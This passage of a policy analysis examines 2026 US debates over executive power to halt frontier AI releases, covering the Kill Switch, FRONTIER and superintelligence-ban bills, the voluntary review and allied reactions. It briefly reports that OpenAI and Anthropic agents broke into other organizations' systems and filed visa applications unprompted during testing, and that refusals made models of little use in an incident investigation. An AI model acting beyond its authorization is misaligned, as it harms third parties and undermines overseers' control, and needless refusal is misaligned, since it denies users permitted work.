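The AI Kill Switch Act couldn't have justified the June order, because it requires an incident that has already happened, not just a warning about a jailbreak. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu's text dates from mid-July, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The companies could argue that the exclusion covers these break-ins.

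The bill gives a developer faster access to a court than the FRONTIER Act does. The developer has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can also ask the D.C. Circuit for review at any time in the first 60 days. But the order stays in force in the meantime and never expires, and the bill gives customers no right to appeal. Officials who find the bill's trigger too demanding can still use export controls.

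Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge before it could halt a model, which largely answers the objection about prior restraint. This needn't take long, because courts can issue temporary orders within hours. The requirement also suits Anthropic, which lost two products because of a letter, and the draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model.

On November 30 Amodei outlined a stricter law. It would include independent safety tests before release and let the government block models that fail them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor.

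Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department had staff and rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would bar anyone from deploying an unreleased advanced system or modifying an existing one during the pause. Officials wouldn't need to find a fault in any particular model. The ban on modifications might stop a developer from retraining a released model to make it safer.

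Another bipartisan proposal is at an earlier stage. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Prospects after the November elections

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, and was before two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That month Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. When the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, any bill that hasn't passed lapses and must be reintroduced.

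Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for a bill, they would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump has opposed binding AI rules, and the FRONTIER Act would give him another reason to veto it because it limits his power to restrict models.

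In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects a strong standalone bill to have trouble getting past a veto. He sees some signs of large bipartisan majorities for narrower measures, including mandatory incident reports and "kill switches". A kill switch measure could require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down a model, or it could let an official order them to use it. The first is probably easier to pass, and Lieu's bill includes both.

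Supporters could also attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, as lawmakers are trying to do by adding chip export controls to the annual defense bill. Committees may compete over who handles AI, and some incoming chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on it. States may act first, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships. If Congress adopted Trahan's revised version, states could keep laws stricter than the federal one.

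Congress can examine the June order without passing a new law. Members of both parties have already written to the Commerce Department about it, but the department doesn't have to answer. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the Amazon report, CAISI's test results, and any unpublished terms of the settlement.

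## Whether the executive should control model releases

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market and got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, without a new law and with little public explanation. People have since disagreed about whether the president's officials should decide when to stop an AI model, and which rules should bind them if they do. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks a government should never stop one.

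### Whether the voluntary review works as a license

Executive Order 14409 calls its pre-release review voluntary. In July the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thinks a review isn't voluntary if officials can punish a developer for declining it. His late-June Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, calls the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Ball discloses that he was about to join OpenAI, which had just limited its own launch. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the scheme a "licensing system in disguise". An unnamed AI executive told Politico that it amounted to "a de facto European-style licensing regime" (The Next Web, 2026).

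David Sacks, who was close to the president, had raised the same objection before the order existed. In May, Trump called off a signing ceremony for an earlier version about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned him that morning to warn that a voluntary review could become licensing. Three weeks later, Sacks was publicly defending the export controls on Anthropic.

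The delayed launch of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for Ball's view. OpenAI agreed to the delay just two weeks after Anthropic lost two products, so it had an obvious reason to fear refusing. That doesn't prove coercion, since developers also hold models back by choice, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Cato goes further and argues that companies that don't submit to testing will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case doesn't support that claim, but it does show that testing may not protect a developer. Government testers had attacked the model before its launch, and Anthropic lost it anyway after another company reported a jailbreak. In this respect the scheme is worse for developers than a license, which a company can normally rely on until officials revoke it by a known procedure. Cato makes a similar comparison with the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals, which it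 considers deeply flawed. But the agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, under a law that Congress wrote.

A Just Security commentary on the executive order predicted that courts would stop any permit system that had no plausible basis in a statute. That may be legally right, but the June restriction ended before any judge ruled on it. A company deciding whether to cooperate can't count on a court to help it in time.

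### Who should choose the first users

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected in June to the idea of the government picking a company's customers. By then officials had approved roughly 20 partners for GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web. In July, the day after OpenAI announced the model's wide release, Altman told CNBC it had been "a very productive process" and that both sides would learn to do it better. He may have changed his mind, but he also had good reason to avoid criticizing officials who would soon review his next model.

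Officials can help choose who gets access, since they may know which customers have ties to a hostile state. Developers don't choose neutrally either. Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business customers in their early-access programs, according to CNBC's report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*.

But an official who favors certain customers is using public power, unlike a developer that favors its best customers to make money from its own product. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the review, accept that letting the government help choose partners allows officials to pick winners and losers, but they think the security benefit outweighs that drawback.

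In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers the list of approved organizations the least examined part of the process and perhaps the most important. Researchers, small firms and civil society groups can't negotiate for a place on the list if nobody publishes the criteria. Published criteria could also let outsiders judge a list fairly, whether officials or the developer drew it up.

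### What a delay costs

Ball argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 took up about a tenth of it. A 30-day review followed by a two-week partner preview would take up more than a third, unless the developer started the review before the model was finished. The developer loses less if competitors have to wait equally long, but Chinese developers don't have to wait at all.

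Ball also predicted that officials would refuse every request for a public release until they had a safety standard to apply, but they cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, well before they finished the framework. His broader point still holds, since nobody outside the government could say what had made the models safe enough. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

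A review can also overrun because the government has too few testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. According to Axios, the Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration's AI plan assigns to it. CAISI's budget was $15 million according to Axios and $10 million according to the Associated Press.

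The security executives who protested in June complained instead that the order had taken good tools away from defenders. This is a strong objection to a complete shutdown but a weaker one to a short preview, because a preview is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get the model. How well that works depends on which partners get the preview.

Ball adds that developers can't learn to build good safeguards without seeing how the public uses a model. Anthropic's later work on Fable 5's biology classifier fits this, but it doesn't follow that the public should get every model immediately. A developer can learn from use cautiously by launching with strict safeguards and relaxing them later, as Anthropic did.

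### Chinese open-weight models

Critics also argue that restricting an American model achieves little if people can download a comparable Chinese one. Stratfor warned in June that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals win in foreign markets.

The five senators who wrote to the administration in August give two examples of this danger. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because refusals made the American models of little use. The Office of Senator Gillibrand also reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order. The first example is more useful, though it concerns the harm from cautious safeguards more than from a government order. The share price shows at most what investors expected, and the senators don't say whether the laboratory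 had other good news.

Whether Chinese models are comparable depends on the model and task they are measured against. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 at finding the known flaws in Anthropic's comparison tests, but that doesn't show that any open model can match Mythos 5 on unfamiliar code.

The senators say Chinese models are "rapidly narrowing the performance gap", while Trump told Axios that the United States is leading everybody "by a lot". Both statements imply an American lead, but neither says how large it is. A general benchmark wouldn't be enough to measure the gap that matters here, since a model can write good essays and still be poor at hacking. Testers would have to compare the hacking skills of Mythos 5 with those of a newer open model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

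The value of restricting a powerful American model depends on how far open models trail it. If they trail by a year, keeping the model from attackers could give defenders many months to repair their systems. If they trail by six weeks, a long restriction mostly makes American developers lose customers. The administration could also argue that a restriction would lengthen the lead by making it harder for Chinese companies to copy the model's abilities through distillation.

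The government's other policies weaken that argument. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the bureau that stopped Fable and Mythos was permissive about chips "in exchange for a cut of the take". He called this "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports.

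The voluntary framework isn't designed to deal with Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted once developers release them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, expects this to help Chinese open-source companies. But reviewing American models more lightly wouldn't make Chinese models safer. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and liability for American companies that host them.

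### A power to stop models, with limits

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the president to have a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and to one person having sole control. An administration could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. Or it could delay one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

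These examples are hypothetical, but people on the right share the worry. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that an administration could hold frontier models "hostage for political concessions", for instance by demanding changes to a model's output about federal policy. Cato argues that the risk of political retaliation is particularly high for a product people use to express themselves.

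The record doesn't prove favoritism in the June case. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon raises suspicion, but officials also delayed OpenAI's model, and they restored Anthropic's within three weeks. Because the criteria are unpublished, even an official who treated both companies fairly couldn't show it.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, and proposes five questions that a fair process should answer:

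- What makes a model subject to review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organizations get access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy's answer to the question about time is the most demanding. Once the review period ended, the developer would be free to release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their reasons. This would have given OpenAI a latest launch date for GPT-5.6. But without a law suited to stopping a hosted model, officials might have to choose between improvising an order and allowing a dangerous model to be released. The default would therefore work much better alongside such a law.

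The senators asked many of the same questions and added one about informal pressure, asking how officials record the changes they request from a developer. Such a record would let a court or Congress tell whether officials had made a request or a threat. The senators also asked how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an ability that is dangerous in itself, and how it applies that distinction equally to developers with similar models.

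### What a cyber review misses

Some critics think the scheme is too weak. Another Just Security article calls the order's cybersecurity test worthwhile but says its main flaw is that the review isn't mandatory. Some of Trump's supporters also favor mandatory testing. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged the president to require it for advanced models, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

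The cyber benchmark may also miss loss of control, in which a model does harmful things nobody asked it to do. In the agent incidents that came to light from July to September, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. In October, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

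Incidents like these happened while the developers were still testing the models, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent them. A cyber benchmark is of some use, since a model needs some hacking skill to break into a network. But it measures only what a model can do when asked, and in these incidents the models acted on their own.

De Mooy warns that testing single models also misses the risks of many agents working together, sharing information and using each other's tools. Ball thinks the government should regulate the company instead of each model, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and future models may change every day. He proposes government-licensed private auditors who would check whether a developer follows its own safety plan.

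Ball's proposal would cover the testing stage, where this year's incidents happened, but a developer with a lax plan could pass the audit. Ball concedes this weakness, but argues that developers currently know best how to write such plans and that auditors could help set stricter standards after a few years. Until then, an audit would probably be better at detecting that a company had broken its plan than that the plan was too weak.

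### The administration's defense

The administration can argue that executive control lets it act quickly. Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous model, and Amazon's warning on June 11 seemed to require an answer within hours. Officials may also have classified information about foreign hackers that they can't show to a developer or the public. And by working with companies instead of waiting for a statute, they can adjust their methods for each new model.

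Frazier and Rozenshtein made a good case for the cooperative approach in May, before the order existed. They wrote that without a settled process, the government would get access to models through back channels, and the first serious AI cyberattack would cause a panicked overreaction. But they thought only Congress could make the policy stable. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 seventeen days after their article appeared. By then Trump had signed the order, but agencies hadn't designed the process.

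The need for speed justifies acting on June 12 without a finished rulebook, but it doesn't explain why the framework stayed secret after officials finished it in August. A statute can also allow a quick provisional order, as the FRONTIER Act would. Officials can publish a threshold without revealing classified methods. De Mooy notes that export rules long set public limits for encryption key length and computer performance while the government kept its own assessments secret. AI capabilities are harder to express as a single number than key length is, so a public threshold would be rougher, but most developers could still tell from it whether to expect a review.

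Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies merely cooperate. If officials approve a release, someone should be able to ask what they approved and why.

The administration has since moved towards stricter requirements for some problems. Jay Clayton, who leads its Super Intelligence Force, said in October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reports that his group is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Clayton also said he didn't want to hold developers back. The group's recommendations to Trump are due 120 days after its creation, around February 1, 2027.

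### Anthropic's position

Anthropic is the best-known target of the government's power, and it also supports expanding that power. In June it said the standard behind the order would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. But its draft bill would let a judge halt a model at the government's request, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory safety tests that could block a release.

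These positions are consistent because Anthropic objects to an official stopping a model on undisclosed evidence, but not to a law that requires officials to prove their case.

Anthropic would also benefit from such a law. The law would bind competitors, some of which spend less on safety, and a large company can pay for testing more easily than a small one. Protection from sudden export orders would reassure investors as Anthropic prepares to sell shares. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

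That is a reason to read Anthropic's proposals carefully, but not to dismiss them. Mandatory tests would delay Anthropic's own models too, and it has already postponed training its next one. Legislators can make the tests less of a barrier to competitors by exempting developers whose models are well below the frontier and having the government pay for some of the tests. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer a single federal tester, and it has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

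### Allied governments

Foreign governments learned in June that Washington could cut off their hospitals, banks and ministries from an American model within hours. President Emmanuel Macron of France told other leaders at the G7 summit that such a cutoff would hurt both European users and the American companies that sell to them. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies need free access to advanced AI to protect their critical infrastructure. 24 Канал's *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ*, a Ukrainian summary of foreign press reports, adds that the leaders discussed a network of "trusted partners" who would keep access under future restrictions.

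Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether Britain's dependence on American companies had become a critical vulnerability. Computer Weekly reports that the government's spokeswoman didn't answer the question directly but stressed that the country needed its own AI capabilities. European leaders called for the continent to build its own frontier models, according to Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*.

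Some of this reaction served other interests. European politicians had wanted a stronger domestic technology industry for years. Aidan Gomez, who said the restrictions confirmed the danger of depending on a few technology giants, runs Cohere, an AI company that competes with them. But the concern outlasted the restriction. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) still described the brief shutoff as a source of Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

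Allies have mostly responded by trying to get closer to the American system while preparing alternatives. In late June the EU and several European governments joined an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. On July 1 the European Commission said it wanted more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, and that it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios report, also quotes an Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, who wanted strategic partners to help design the controls instead of having them imposed.

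Published criteria would help foreign customers less than they would help American developers. A well-reasoned order with a right of appeal would still cut off a hospital in Lyon from the model, and the hospital has no vote in the United States and probably no standing in its courts. The hospital needs notice, time to switch to another model, or an exemption for essential services. Officials would have to weigh an exemption against the risk that access would be diverted to a foreign intelligence service.

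Allies that can't get such assurances may turn to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open-weight models and the best Chinese ones. The June order may therefore have given some governments a reason to adopt Chinese models, which Washington least wants them to use.

### Where the camps agree and where they don't

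On September 9, more than two dozen groups that disagree about how much to regulate AI asked Trump to publish the August framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatures from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favor limited government, and from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, which favor more regulation. The signatories accept that officials may need to withhold some parts, but argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts small and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Semafor reports that another group, Protect Democracy, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

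Support for published criteria therefore extends well beyond the companies that officials review. Most of the critics also want similar models to get similar treatment. Time limits have a little less explicit support, but De Mooy wants a maximum review period, the senators asked about deadlines, and the Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary. The administration's own order capped government access at 30 days. Clear criteria might have prevented the June dispute. A source familiar with it told Axios that officials might not have used export controls if they and the industry had already agreed on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak.

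Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts that could be checked. Testers could measure how far open models trail the best American models at hacking. The government's clearinghouse could count how many serious flaws partners fix during a preview, which would show whether delays help defenders. Records of every request to delay a model, including the reason and the length of the delay, would help show whether officials treat companies equally.

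People could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks a single AI-assisted attack could shut down hospitals across a country will accept many unnecessary release delays to prevent it. Ball fears that only the government and a few powerful companies will be able to use the best models, and he would accept more risk from wide release to avoid that. People also differ in which institutions they trust. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, though the president has more power to abuse. Supporters of a statute want Congress to set the rules and courts to enforce them, because they don't want to rely on the judgment of either one. That will be slower in some emergencies, and people who fear a dangerous model more than an unchecked official will be less willing to accept a slow response.
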